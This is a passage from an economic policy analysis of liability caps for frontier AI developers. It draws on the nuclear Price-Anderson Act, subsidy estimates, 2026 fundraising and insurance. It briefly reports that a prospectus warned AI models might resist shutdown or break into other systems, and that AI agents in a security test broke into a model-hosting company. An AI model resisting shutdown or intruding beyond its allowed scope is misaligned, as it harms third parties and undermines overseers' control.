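So a cap of $15 billion would mainly help the giants, not the small companies that the word "infant" brings to mind. A start-up that expects to become a giant would get some value from a cap that will protect it later. A small developer may also depend on a large partner, such as a cloud company, that could be sued in its own right and has far more to lose, as General Electric did in 1957. But channeling liability to the developer would protect the partner without a cap.

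### A utility in 1957

The Price-Anderson Act gave utilities much more than a cap, which explains why they wanted it even if a cap as high as $560 million is useless to a company with few assets.

An imaginary utility in 1957 has $400 million of its own assets and the $60 million of insurance that the pools offered. Its reactor does $2 billion of damage, but victims can collect at most $460 million from the utility.

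| Rule | From the utility's own assets | From insurers | From the government | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Act | $400 million | $60 million | nothing | $460 million |
| Cap of $560 million, nothing else | $400 million | $60 million | nothing | $460 million |
| Cap of $60 million, nothing else | nothing | $60 million | nothing | $60 million |
| The Act as passed | nothing | $60 million | $500 million | $560 million |

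A $560 million cap alone would have been worthless to this utility, whose total assets were worth less than that. The federal indemnity saved the utility. Under the Act, the owners kept $400 million they would otherwise have lost, victims received $100 million more, and taxpayers paid $500 million. The Act was a good deal for everyone except taxpayers, and they were unlikely to have to pay.

The Act would have been worse for the victims of a richer utility. If the company had owned $1 billion, its owners would have saved all of it, half at the expense of taxpayers and half at the expense of victims.

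For large reactors, the third party that pays is now the rest of the industry. After a meltdown, the reactor's operator owes the same retrospective premium as every other operator, so it pays only about one percent of the cap.

A cap for AI without an indemnity or a pool would put a developer in one of the middle two rows of the table. The cap would have no effect on a company with assets below it. It would protect a richer company by leaving victims to bear losses that the company could have paid for.

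### What the simple sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that investors care only about averages. Many defenders of liability caps would object, because a small chance of ruin may frighten investors more than its average cost suggests.

A cap's value to investors depends on who they are. A pension fund with shares in a thousand companies loses little if one of them goes bankrupt, so it doesn't have much reason to demand extra compensation for that risk. But a disaster costing $1 trillion would probably lower the value of the other 999 too, and investors do demand extra compensation for losses that come in bad times.

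Government loan guarantees give some idea of how much more than its average saving a cap might be worth to investors. The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Loan Guarantees for the Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* estimated that, for hypothetical projects of low to moderate risk, a guarantee would cost the government between 1 and 6 percent of the loan on average. Its "fair value", roughly what a private guarantor would charge, was between 9 and 21 percent. The fair value was therefore about nine times the average cost at the bottom of the two ranges and three and a half times at the top. If investors in the trillion-dollar developer valued a cap at nine times its average saving, it would be worth about $2.6 billion a year to them, or 0.26 percent of the company's value. To get to five percentage points, they would have to value it at 175 times the average saving.

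Founders and employees might care about a cap far more than a pension fund does, because they may have nearly all their wealth in one company. But Trout expects the people who run young technology companies to be overconfident and optimistic, in which case they would give too little thought to a remote disaster.

Bankruptcy is a stronger objection. In the illustration, the victims cannot collect $700 billion of the company's value. If that was the value of a working business, and only the bankruptcy destroyed it, then the cap would save the owners $985 billion and cost the victims $285 billion by keeping the company alive. This is the best economic argument for a cap, because the cap would prevent waste as well as move a loss from one group to another.

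But courts can often keep a bankrupt company running and give its creditors shares in it. If they did so here, victims could collect the $700 billion, and the cap would take it away from them. Delaying payment, as the yearly limit on nuclear retrospective premiums does, can also prevent bankruptcy without reducing the amount owed.

The owners can't lose more than the $1 trillion their shares are worth, so at an annual probability of 1 in 1,000, no protection can save them more than $1 billion a year on average. If bankruptcy would wipe them out and risk is priced at the highest market rate, nine times the average loss, protection is worth about $9 billion a year, or 0.9 percent of the company's value. Investors would notice that, but it is less than a fifth of five percentage points, even with every assumption in the owners' favor.

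Legal costs change the result less. Lawyers' fees come out of the same assets the victims are trying to collect, so long litigation hurts victims as well as owners. A cap would save the cost of arguing over damage above $15 billion, because the developer would not have to pay for it, but the parties would still argue about fault and causation for damage below that amount. Strict liability would do more than a cap to shorten the case.

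Trout argued in an earlier paper that developers need a cap because, with risks so large and uncertain, insurance premiums would be prohibitive without one. Insurers have good reason to charge extra for uncertainty. If several of them estimate a risk that nobody understands, the one that guesses too low offers the cheapest policy and wins the business, which economists call the winner's curse. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suggests that the extra charge is a way to avoid this.

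Without the cap, the trillion-dollar company would need another $285 billion of cover. In his later paper, Trout assumes that American property and casualty insurance costs on average 2 to 3 percent of the sum insured. At that rate the cover would cost between $5.7 billion and $8.6 billion a year, up to thirty times the average loss. But no one would sell that much cover, because Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion.

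However, unless a statute requires full insurance, the company can insure what it can afford and leave its shareholders with the rest of the risk, as large companies routinely do. Insurers' prices are therefore a good reason not to require $300 billion of cover, but not a good reason to stop victims from collecting that much from a company that has it.

Finally, a disaster would hurt the owners in ways that have nothing to do with damages. Anthony Heyes, an economist writing in the magazine Regulation (2002), pointed out that a nuclear accident would cost the operator an enormous amount even with Price-Anderson, because it would damage the plant and the operator's reputation. An AI developer would lose customers and might have to withdraw its models. If those losses wiped out the $700 billion, the owners would lose $1 trillion without a cap and $715 billion with one. An investor too frightened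 to risk the first loss wouldn't be much reassured by the second. The disaster could also make the cap less valuable by reducing the value of the company's assets. If demand for AI collapsed, chips and data centers sold for half their old price, and collectible assets fell to $150 billion, the cap would save the owners only $135 billion.

### Putting a price on the nuclear cap

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, a chapter of the 2008 study, defines the subsidy from the nuclear liability cap as the premium for full insurance minus the premium for insurance up to the cap. Operators save that difference every year because they don't have to buy coverage above the cap.

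A liability cap is a subsidy even if no accident ever exceeds it. Benjamin Zycher disagreed in 1992, arguing that there would be a subsidy only if an accident exceeded the limit, which has never happened. Heyes replied that if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. Similarly, the trillion-dollar developer gets its $285 million a year, on average, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

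A better objection concerns the comparison with full insurance. When accidents can be of many sizes, the average yearly damage above a cap is a sum over all of them. Write P(L > x) for the yearly probability that damage exceeds x. The expected damage between the cap and some higher amount M is then

∫ P(L > x) dx, taken from x = C to x = M

If M is the worst possible accident, this gives the subsidy as the Congressional Budget Office defines it. But without the cap an operator could lose only what it had, so the owners' saving stops growing at M = W. In the AI illustration, the saving on full insurance, priced at the average cost of the damage, would be $985 million a year, but the owners would save only $285 million. The other $700 million is damage that victims would have borne with or without the cap.

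Geoffrey Rothwell, who co-wrote the first estimate of the subsidy, later made a similar point. According to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, his 2002 policy brief argued that companies in hazardous industries normally buy what insurance they can and are liable beyond that only up to the value of the firm. By the same account, he concluded that the Act had given the industry no direct subsidy and protected the public better than ordinary liability would. This is plausible for an operator with few assets, now that other operators would pay most of the damages. It is less convincing for a utility that has more assets than it would owe to the pool, since the cap still protects the remainder.

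Dubin and Rothwell (1990) made the first estimate in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*. They started with the premiums for the first $160 million of coverage, which reflect the insurers' view of small accidents, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the probability of a worst-case loss. To cover the accidents in between, they fitted a log-logistic curve, which allows for a few losses far larger than the typical one. They used the curve to calculate what operators would have paid to insure the damage above the cap: $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, when the cap was $560 million, and $22 million after the 1988 amendments raised it to about $7 billion.

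Eight years later, in a comment on *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that the original estimate rested on a misreading of the insurance contracts' terms, which had inflated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Dividing the $22 million by those factors gives $2.2 million to $5.5 million.

The Congressional Budget Office based its estimate on engineering studies rather than premiums. It took the probability of fatal accidents from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assessment of the Surry power station in Virginia, and the pattern of injuries and property damage from a Department of Energy model of a release near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. The estimate came to about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

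The Congressional Budget Office's published numbers don't produce its stated result. It describes an accident that does $500 billion of damage and happens three times in every 100 million years, which averages $15,000 a year, a fortieth of that result. Either one of the numbers is a misprint or the text leaves out a step in the calculation. The agency does warn that its figure is not a precise estimate, and adds that even a premium of $6 million a year would raise the cost of the electricity by only 1 percent.

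| Estimate | Method | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, before 1982 | Insurance premiums and a fitted curve | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell, after 1988 | The same | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | The same, with the contracts reread | $2.2 million to $5.5 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | Engineering risk studies | $0.6 million |

According to Grist, the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, put the subsidy at roughly $30 million per reactor per year in 1991 dollars. That estimate may not be independent of the others, since Heyes wrote in 2002 that he knew of only two formal attempts to measure the subsidy, his own and the one it corrected. When a Canadian court considered that country's nuclear cap in the mid-1990s, the expert witness had no Canadian estimate and cited Dubin and Rothwell's $22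 million.

### Why the answers are so far apart

The estimates differ partly because they define the subsidy differently. The cap was $560 million in one and about $10 billion in another, and an insurance premium includes the insurer's costs and its charge for uncertainty, while an engineer's estimate of average losses does not. The main problem, though, is that all of the subsidy comes from accidents that have never happened in the United States, so estimating it requires guessing how quickly accidents become rarer as they get bigger.

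Suppose everyone agrees that a reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing more than $100 million in damage, and that the worst possible accident would cause $500 billion. Liability is capped at $10 billion. People can still disagree about how much less likely an accident is when it causes ten times as much damage.

| An accident ten times as large is | Yearly chance of damage above $10 billion | Expected yearly damage above the cap |
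|---|---|---|
| 100 times rarer | 1 in 10 million | about $1,000 |
| 10 times rarer | 1 in 100,000 | about $390,000 |
| about 3 times rarer | 1 in 10,000 | about $12 million |

These numbers are invented, but log-logistic curves behave in nearly this way in the tail. All three rows start from the same chance of an accident above $100 million, yet the result in the last row is about 12,000 times that in the first. A century of data on small claims would do little to show which row is closest to the truth.

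Dubin and Rothwell's method assumes that insurers know the real odds of an accident and set premiums accordingly, so an economist can infer the odds from the premium. Heyes thought insurers didn't know the odds either, and called this "symmetric ignorance". He didn't believe his own number was closer to the truth than the one it corrected. He guessed that the subsidy could be anywhere from half a cent to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, a range better read as an admission of ignorance than as a measurement. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time, that would be $39 million to $2.4 billion a year. Even the bottom of this range is above the $33 million, in 2001 dollars, that he gives as Dubin and Rothwell's highest estimate.

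If the low estimates are right, the industry's strong support for the cap is strange. Vice President Dick Cheney said that without renewal of the Act "nobody's going to invest in nuclear power plants", and the Congressional Research Service reports that the industry still considers the limits a prerequisite for building reactors in the United States. Heyes took the lobbying as evidence that companies think the subsidy is large. The evidence is weak, because a company would lobby to keep even a modest benefit that costs it nothing. Investors in a reactor also face much larger risks than accident liability. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the 75 American plants built between 1966 and 1986 cost on average about three times what their owners had projected. By comparison, even Dubin and Rothwell's $33 million would add only 5 or 6 percent to the cost of the electricity.

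Cheney could still have been right if directors feared losing the whole company, regardless of the average cost of that risk. That was the utilities' complaint in 1957. Estimates of the subsidy can't settle this, because they measure the protection's average value, not what people would do without it.

### The same exercise for AI

Nobody could repeat these calculations for a frontier AI developer with any confidence. Dubin and Rothwell started from insurers' prices for nuclear liability. Trout thinks existing policies will probably cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations, but that they exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure and limit what the insurer pays on any one claim. He concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against AI catastrophes. Current premiums therefore reflect the risk of harms like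 chatbot mistakes and are little help in estimating the expected losses from an engineered pandemic.

The engineering approach is no easier. Analysts can study a reactor by listing the ways its pumps, pipes and operators might fail, and the design stays roughly the same for forty years. An AI developer releases a new model every few months, each with different capabilities and so different ways it could cause harm. A reactor accident also happens in one place, with a known number of people living nearby. Copies of one AI model run in thousands of businesses at once, so a single flaw could harm all of them on the same day.

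The cap's value also depends on how likely a court is to hold the user responsible instead of the developer, a probability the nuclear economists could mostly leave out. The $285 million in the illustration assumes that the developer always loses. If it lost one case in three, the cap would save its owners $95 million a year.

Still, investors need to know much less than the public does. Whatever the worst case, a cap can't save the owners more than W − C times the chance of being held liable for more than the cap. To decide whether a $15 billion cap matters, an investor needs to estimate how likely a $15 billion judgment is and how much the company has to lose. Victims' losses can exceed the company's assets, so anyone estimating the cost of a fund for them has to guess how bad the worst disaster could be.

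## Capital raised by frontier AI developers without a cap

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading independent AI developers, together raised about $300 billion in 2026, although no statute limits what either would owe after a catastrophe. This is the most direct evidence on the first premise of the 1957 argument, that investors will stay away without a cap. But it does not settle the question, because investors may have bought for reasons that would no longer hold after a disaster.

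### What the developers raised

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Amount | Valuation | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI |
| By June | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | Press reports |
| June | SpaceX, which owns xAI | $85.7 billion | $1.77 trillion | Public share sale |
| November 6 | OpenAI | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | Unnamed sources |
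| November 18 | Anthropic | $107.3 billion | $1.5 trillion | Securities filings |

The row for OpenAI's November round is the least certain. Bloomberg reported the round from unnamed sources, and The Rio Times could find no written statement about it from OpenAI (*OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion*, 2026).

OpenAI's March round began in February with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. In late September Bloomberg reported that the company wanted at least $30 billion more, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It had to lower both figures. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) gives the reduced target as $15 billion to $20 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relays a social media post, citing CNBC, that put the total at $15 billion by November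 12, but this evidence is thin. The $1.25 trillion valuation was still 47 percent above the one in March.

Anthropic's value rose faster. The Financial Times reported a private round at $300 billion in December 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). By the start of June the company was reportedly worth about $965 billion, after a $65 billion round that Particle News describes. In its initial public offering (IPO) in November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, above its original range of $70 to $78. A private placement with selected investors added $26 billion. The valuation was $1.5 trillion including employees' stock options and $1.1 trillion without them, according to the Reuters report carried in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. The shares closed their first day of trading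 at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*.

Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Half of the $33.2 billion came in the third quarter. The company spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of the year and another $5 billion in the third quarter. It has also promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years and SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic's historic debut to put AI's promise and peril to Wall St* puts its total promised spending at nearly $900 billion by the time of the IPO.

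Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in a round that included $3 billion from the Saudi company Humain in February, and then merged with his rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX's IPO in June raised $75 billion, which rose to $85.7 billion after the underwriters exercised their option on extra shares. HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* gives SpaceX's valuation as $1.77 trillion. SpaceX also needs money for rockets and satellites, so only part of the IPO money counts as investment in AI.

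Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work out of advertising profits. Google still announced in June that it planned to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophe

A company that sells shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus that lists the main risks to the business. Anthropic published its 335-page prospectus on October 26, and 93 of those pages describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," that its models might resist being shut down or break into other companies' systems, and that criminals might use them to develop weapons.

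Anthropic also said that people harmed by its models could sue and that its insurance might not cover the damages. After a catastrophe, it wrote, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have the capacity to cover the losses. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning of "potentially significant uninsured losses," because Anthropic may be unable to buy some kinds of AI insurance at a reasonable price, or at all.

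Some of Anthropic's legal risks have already become real. Its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company also disclosed a demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission. According to Moran, advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models that could cause catastrophic harm.

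Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses with no upper limit. These show that Anthropic will take on an open-ended obligation when it wants the business enough. But companies usually give them for narrow risks, such as a copyright claim against a customer, so they don't show that Anthropic would accept unlimited liability for a pandemic.

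Commentators disagree about how much to read into the warnings. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of. Shareholders find it harder to sue over a loss the company warned them about. David Hsu of the Wharton School saw more than routine caution and called the risk a governance issue with "potentially societal consequences." The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing down the danger to sound as normal as possible.

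Whatever its motive, Anthropic told investors in writing what the nuclear industry told Congress in 1957, that private insurers could not cover the worst case. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that investors ordered about six times as many shares as were on sale. So the second premise of the nuclear argument can be true of a company while the first is false. But investors may not have thought much about the warning, since Bloomberg Law adds that the insurance disclosures received "far less attention."

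### Independent labs and large groups

An independent lab has only its own assets to lose in court. Until recently that wasn't much, and Trout doubted in 2025 that the smaller developers could pay a $20 billion judgment. Anthropic now has much more. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that it held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June. It also held $19.3 billion in short-term investments. It gets about $79.4 billion of the IPO money, since existing shareholders sold some of the shares, and $26 billion from the private placement. The total is about $237 billion, ignoring whatever it has earned and spent since June.

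Investors therefore added about $105 billion to what victims could collect, three weeks after receiving a warning that much of the risk was uninsured. They could have asked Anthropic to raise the money in stages, which would have left less of it available to victims at any one time. Instead, the company increased the offering by about 19 percent.

Victims might not get all $237 billion. Many of Anthropic's computing contracts require payment "regardless of actual usage," so its suppliers could also claim against it in bankruptcy. If Anthropic owed suppliers $300 billion and victims $1 trillion, and the money were divided in proportion to those debts, victims would collect about $182 billion.

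Google's position is much closer to that of the utilities in 1957, because its shareholders could also lose the search and advertising business if its models caused a catastrophe. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are among the companies that would save the most from a cap, and they have been investing heavily without one.

Google may have little choice but to invest in AI. If people start asking chatbots questions instead of using a search engine, Google could lose its main business by staying out, whereas a utility in 1957 could keep burning coal. Trout describes the AI industry as being in an existential race for market share. Google's investment is therefore poor evidence that its directors are unconcerned about liability, but it is still good evidence that they don't need a cap to invest.

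The merger of xAI with SpaceX is further evidence of this. An owner worried about ruinous damages would have a reason to keep an AI developer legally separate from a valuable rocket company. After a merger, people with claims against xAI may be able to collect from the rocket business too, depending on whether xAI remains a separate company within the group. Evidently, SpaceX's owners either thought the benefits of merging outweighed that risk or did not consider it.

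As shareholders in OpenAI, Amazon and Nvidia can lose only the $50 billion and $30 billion they respectively committed, even without a liability cap from Congress. They can also earn money back by selling chips and computing to AI developers, although a victim could still sue them for their own conduct as suppliers.

### Fundraising after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident showed investors how a developer could owe money to third parties. In mid-September, Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected a liability exemption. About two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, far above its March valuation. Anthropic's record IPO followed in November.

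If liability were keeping investors away, a breach followed by an official refusal of protection should have made raising money harder. The sequence is suggestive, but it can't show what effect either event had.

Anthropic had made its plans before the breach. On June 1 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus (Anthropic, 2026). Its revenue and the demand for its models were growing very quickly, so its valuation might have risen after July even if the breach had cost it something. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the breach.

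OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion and got $1.25 trillion. The reports give reasons other than liability for the difference, so it does not by itself show that liability frightens investors. UNN's *AI giant OpenAI valued at $1.25 trillion* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, mentions worries about excessive spending on infrastructure and new obstacles to building data centers after the midterm elections. CNA reports similar doubts about spending and debt across the industry, and about circular deals in which AI companies, chipmakers and cloud providers fund one another.

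Investors may also have learned very little from Bessent's statement. It did not change the law, and investors who had never expected an exemption had no reason to pay less for the shares. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, and one of its researchers quit, warning that the labs were "gambling with our lives." Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock risk factor about the collapse of civilization.

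Economists usually handle this kind of problem with an event study, which measures how far a share price moved on the day of some news compared with how far it would normally have moved. If R is the return on the share that day and M the return on the whole market, the "abnormal" return is

abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

where a and b describe how the share usually moves with the market, estimated from earlier months. If the news was a surprise and nothing else happened to the company that day, the abnormal return is an estimate of what investors thought the news was worth.

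In September OpenAI and Anthropic had no share prices to study because they were not publicly traded. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX did, but AI liability is only one of many things that affect their share prices.

Even with a perfect share price, the effect of Bessent's testimony would probably be too small to see. In a large enough disaster, a company with $237 billion of collectible assets would save $222 billion under a $15 billion cap. If the chance of such a disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, the cap saves an average of $222 million a year. With future savings discounted at 10 percent a year, that is worth about $2.2 billion today, or 0.15 percent of a $1.5 trillion market value. If the testimony cut the chance of such a cap from 10 percent to 5 percent, the share price should fall by 5 percent of 0.15 percent, which is less than a hundredth of one percent. By comparison, Anthropic's stock fell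 13 percent between the opening trade and the close on its first day of trading.

An event study could detect a much greater fear of liability. If investors were so worried about liability that a cap would raise the company's value by half, the same testimony should have cut the share price by 2.5 percent, which might be detectable on a day with little other news. Now that Anthropic's shares trade daily, economists could look for a movement of that size when Congress next votes on AI liability.

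### Why investors did not wait for a cap

Despite the heavy investment, liability may have deterred some investors, such as cautious pension funds, and a cap might have brought in more money or made it cheaper to raise. But the claim in 1957 was that the nuclear industry would hardly exist without protection, and the AI industry already exists without a cap. If a cap only added to the money already going in, its supporters would have to show that the extra spending was worthwhile, at a time when many investors think the industry spends too much.

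The more interesting question is why the money came, because some of the possible reasons would leave a case for protection.

Limited liability is the simplest explanation for why investors fund frontier AI developers without a cap. Anthropic's shareholders can lose only what they paid but can make many times that if the company does well. This doesn't support the case for a cap, because shareholders already have much of the protection a cap would give them. Limited liability also explains less about Google, which has a large existing business to lose.

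Investors may also expect the government to rescue a developer in trouble. Trout calls this "charity hazard," lists it among the things that weaken the incentive to take care, and asks whether the AI industry has become too big to fail. The collapse of Anthropic alone would hurt several other very large companies, because it has committed to so much future business with its suppliers. If investors are relying on a rescue, they might leave once the government convincingly ruled one out, which would show that they had feared ruin all along, as the 1957 argument requires. Bessent's rejection of an exemption doesn't rule out a rescue, because a government can let a company be sued and then lend it the money to pay.

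This would be a reason to replace an unspoken promise with an explicit one that developers pay for, such as a government backstop with a premium. It is a weaker reason for a cap, which would also reassure investors but would do so by leaving victims unpaid.

A third possibility is that investors have underpriced the risk. Besides overconfidence, Trout expects the industry to show availability bias, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Because there has been no AI catastrophe, people with this bias would underestimate the chance of one. The way shares are sold adds to the underpricing, because the buyers who worry least will pay the most. Other buyers barely consider the risk. CNA cites an estimate that index funds, which buy whatever is in a stock index, would account for about 28 percent of the shares Anthropic offered. The same article quotes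 an analyst who thought some buyers just didn't want to miss out.

Lenders are a useful check on this optimism because they get no share of the profits if things go well. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and thezvi puts the yield on its junior debt, which the company repays only after its other debts, at around 8.5 percent. If a safe government bond paid 5 percent and a failure left the junior lenders with nothing, they would do as well as they would with the government bond if the chance of failure from all causes was a little over 3 percent a year. The lenders clearly don't believe the yearly chance of disaster is anywhere near the 17.5 percent that would make a cap worth five percentage points of return, though they could be making the same mistake as the shareholders.

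If investors are underestimating liability risk, the first very large judgment could make them leave suddenly, and a supporter of a cap might want Congress to act before then. But in that case developers already have more money than well-informed investors would give them, and a cap would keep it that way even after investors recognized the risk. The argument for a cap works only if investors would overreact to an accident, or if AI benefits the rest of society so much that even well-informed investors would put in too little. Both are possible, but neither follows from investors being too optimistic now.

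Investors may doubt that developers will ever owe damages for a catastrophe. Some think catastrophes won't happen, and others may expect courts to blame the user. Developers will never need the cap if these investors are right; otherwise, this is another case of underpricing. Even investors who take the harms seriously would ignore the risk of human extinction. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. No court would be left to award damages, so the share price does not reflect that risk and a cap would not change the developer's liability for it.

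Finally, the returns may be large enough to outweigh the risk of losing everything. Suppose shareholders need an average return of 14 percent a year, as the Congressional Budget Office assumed. If a utility expects a reactor to return 15 percent when nothing goes wrong, its shareholders would accept up to a 0.9 percent chance of losing everything each year. If an AI developer's shareholders expect 30 percent on the same terms, they would accept up to a 12 percent chance each year.

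The difference between 15 and 30 percent was partly due to law. State regulators set the prices utilities could charge, which limited what their owners could make from a successful reactor, while no regulator limits what Anthropic can charge for its models. Anthropic's valuation rose fivefold in less than a year, though early shareholders gained somewhat less because part of the increase was new money. Investors who expect anything similar can tolerate even a serious risk of ruin, so they don't need a cap. Of the possible explanations, this one weakens the infant-industry argument the most, but it also depends the most on AI companies continuing to grow.

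### India's reactor suppliers

The best evidence on the other side comes from India, where a liability rule may have kept companies out. Parliament passed a nuclear liability law in 2010, partly so that American reactor makers such as General Electric and Westinghouse could get insurance and sell reactors there. The law capped the liability of a large reactor's operator at 15 billion rupees, about $160 million at current exchange rates, and the government promised to cover a further amount above that.

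But the law also let the operator recover its payments from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. Indian legislators had reason to want this, because victims of the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal had waited years for what many Indians regarded as far too little money.

Suppliers and their supporters blamed the clause for keeping foreign vendors away. India had hoped to have 20,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020 but has reached only about 6,800. In 2025 Parliament repealed and replaced the law.

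The case counts against the view that companies respond only to the average cost of a liability. A supplier could owe the operator no more than the operator had paid, about $160 million, which General Electric could have afforded. If the clause did keep such companies away, they treated a small and unlikely bill as a serious threat, and AI developers might do the same. But the clause may not have been the only obstacle, since reactor projects in India also had trouble getting land. Vendors who wanted better terms also had an incentive to exaggerate how much the clause mattered.

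India's law already capped the operator's liability, but it did not channel all liability to the operator. The companies that stayed away were suppliers, who earned a fixed price for each reactor, had no share in the profits from decades of electricity, and could sell to other countries instead. A frontier developer keeps the profits from its models, and it can't avoid American liability without giving up American customers. It could, however, refuse to offer a model in one state or small country with unusually harsh rules, so India's experience is a fair warning to a legislature considering such rules on its own.

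The companies that provide chips and computing to AI developers are the ones most like the reactor makers that were reluctant to sell to India. They have agreed to supply Anthropic with hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing, and Amazon and Nvidia have also bought shares in OpenAI. If Congress made them pay for harm caused by a customer's model, they might well become just as reluctant. The Future of Life Institute's model legislation avoids this by exempting infrastructure providers.

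## How frontier AI developers insure themselves without a cap

OpenAI and Anthropic both buy business insurance, but their cover is small compared with the claims they already face in lawsuits. Both companies have considered using investors' money to pay for what insurers won't. A statutory cap would do little to change this, because every insurance policy already has its own limit.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold

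Trout lists three kinds of insurance that might pay when a developer's model causes harm. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers mistakes that cost a client money, such as an AI agent putting a bug in the client's code. Commercial general liability insurance covers injuries and property damage, such as those caused by a machine that runs on the model. Some cyber policies might also pay if an agent opens a security hole. Large customers rarely sign with a supplier that lacks general liability and cyber cover, so a developer would buy those two even if it did not fear lawsuits.

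Very few of these policies mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because the wording neither includes nor excludes AI losses. American courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favor, so silent cover has some value, but it almost certainly doesn't extend to nuclear or radiological harms. The policies also treat all the losses from one mistake as a single claim, with a single limit. In Trout's example, a company with a $5 million limit per claim suffers a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits, and its insurer owes $5 million in total. The same limit would apply to a disaster with a single cause.

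The best figure for OpenAI comes from the Financial Times. Criddle and Harris (2025), in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, reported that the company had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged with the help of the broker Aon. Another source told the newspaper that the amount was significantly lower, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic eye investor funds to settle AI lawsuits, FT reports* (2025). The sources were unnamed, and the $300 million figure is now more than a year old, but they agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses.

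OpenAI could easily afford more. Trout assumes that ordinary business insurance costs 2 to 3 percent of the sum insured, so $300 million of cover would cost $6 million to $9 million a year. Even ten times that would be a minor expense for a company that raised $122 billion in March. The limit is how much cover insurers can supply. Kevin Kalinich, who handles such risks at Aon, said the industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models.

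Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement shows what happens when a claim exceeds a developer's insurance. CSIS describes Anthropic as paying from its own balance sheet, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports only that the company is using internal resources to "help fund" the settlement. EconoFact notes that outsiders don't know how much Anthropic is paying directly. Insurers may have paid part of it. The settlement didn't stop Anthropic from going public a year later.

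OpenAI was considering "self insurance," which means setting money aside for claims instead of paying an insurer to cover them. At the time, it had about $60 billion from investors to draw on. One person also said OpenAI had discussed a captive insurer, according to Briefly's excerpt of the Financial Times article. CSIS says both labs have reportedly explored the idea. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s.

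A captive mostly sets aside money the company already has. Suppose a developer with $10 billion owes $20 billion to victims and another $20 billion to suppliers. If they share its assets in proportion, the victims collect $5 billion. If the developer had earlier put $2 billion of the $10 billion into a captive that pays only victims, they would collect that $2 billion plus a share of the remaining $8 billion, or about $5.8 billion in total. The extra $0.8 billion would come from the suppliers' share. A captive adds outside money only if it passes some of its risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

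Still, in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) expects the major AI companies to choose captives if insurers start excluding AI catastrophes. Smaller competitors can't afford captives, so they would have to pay very high premiums or go uninsured.

### Contract limits and injured strangers

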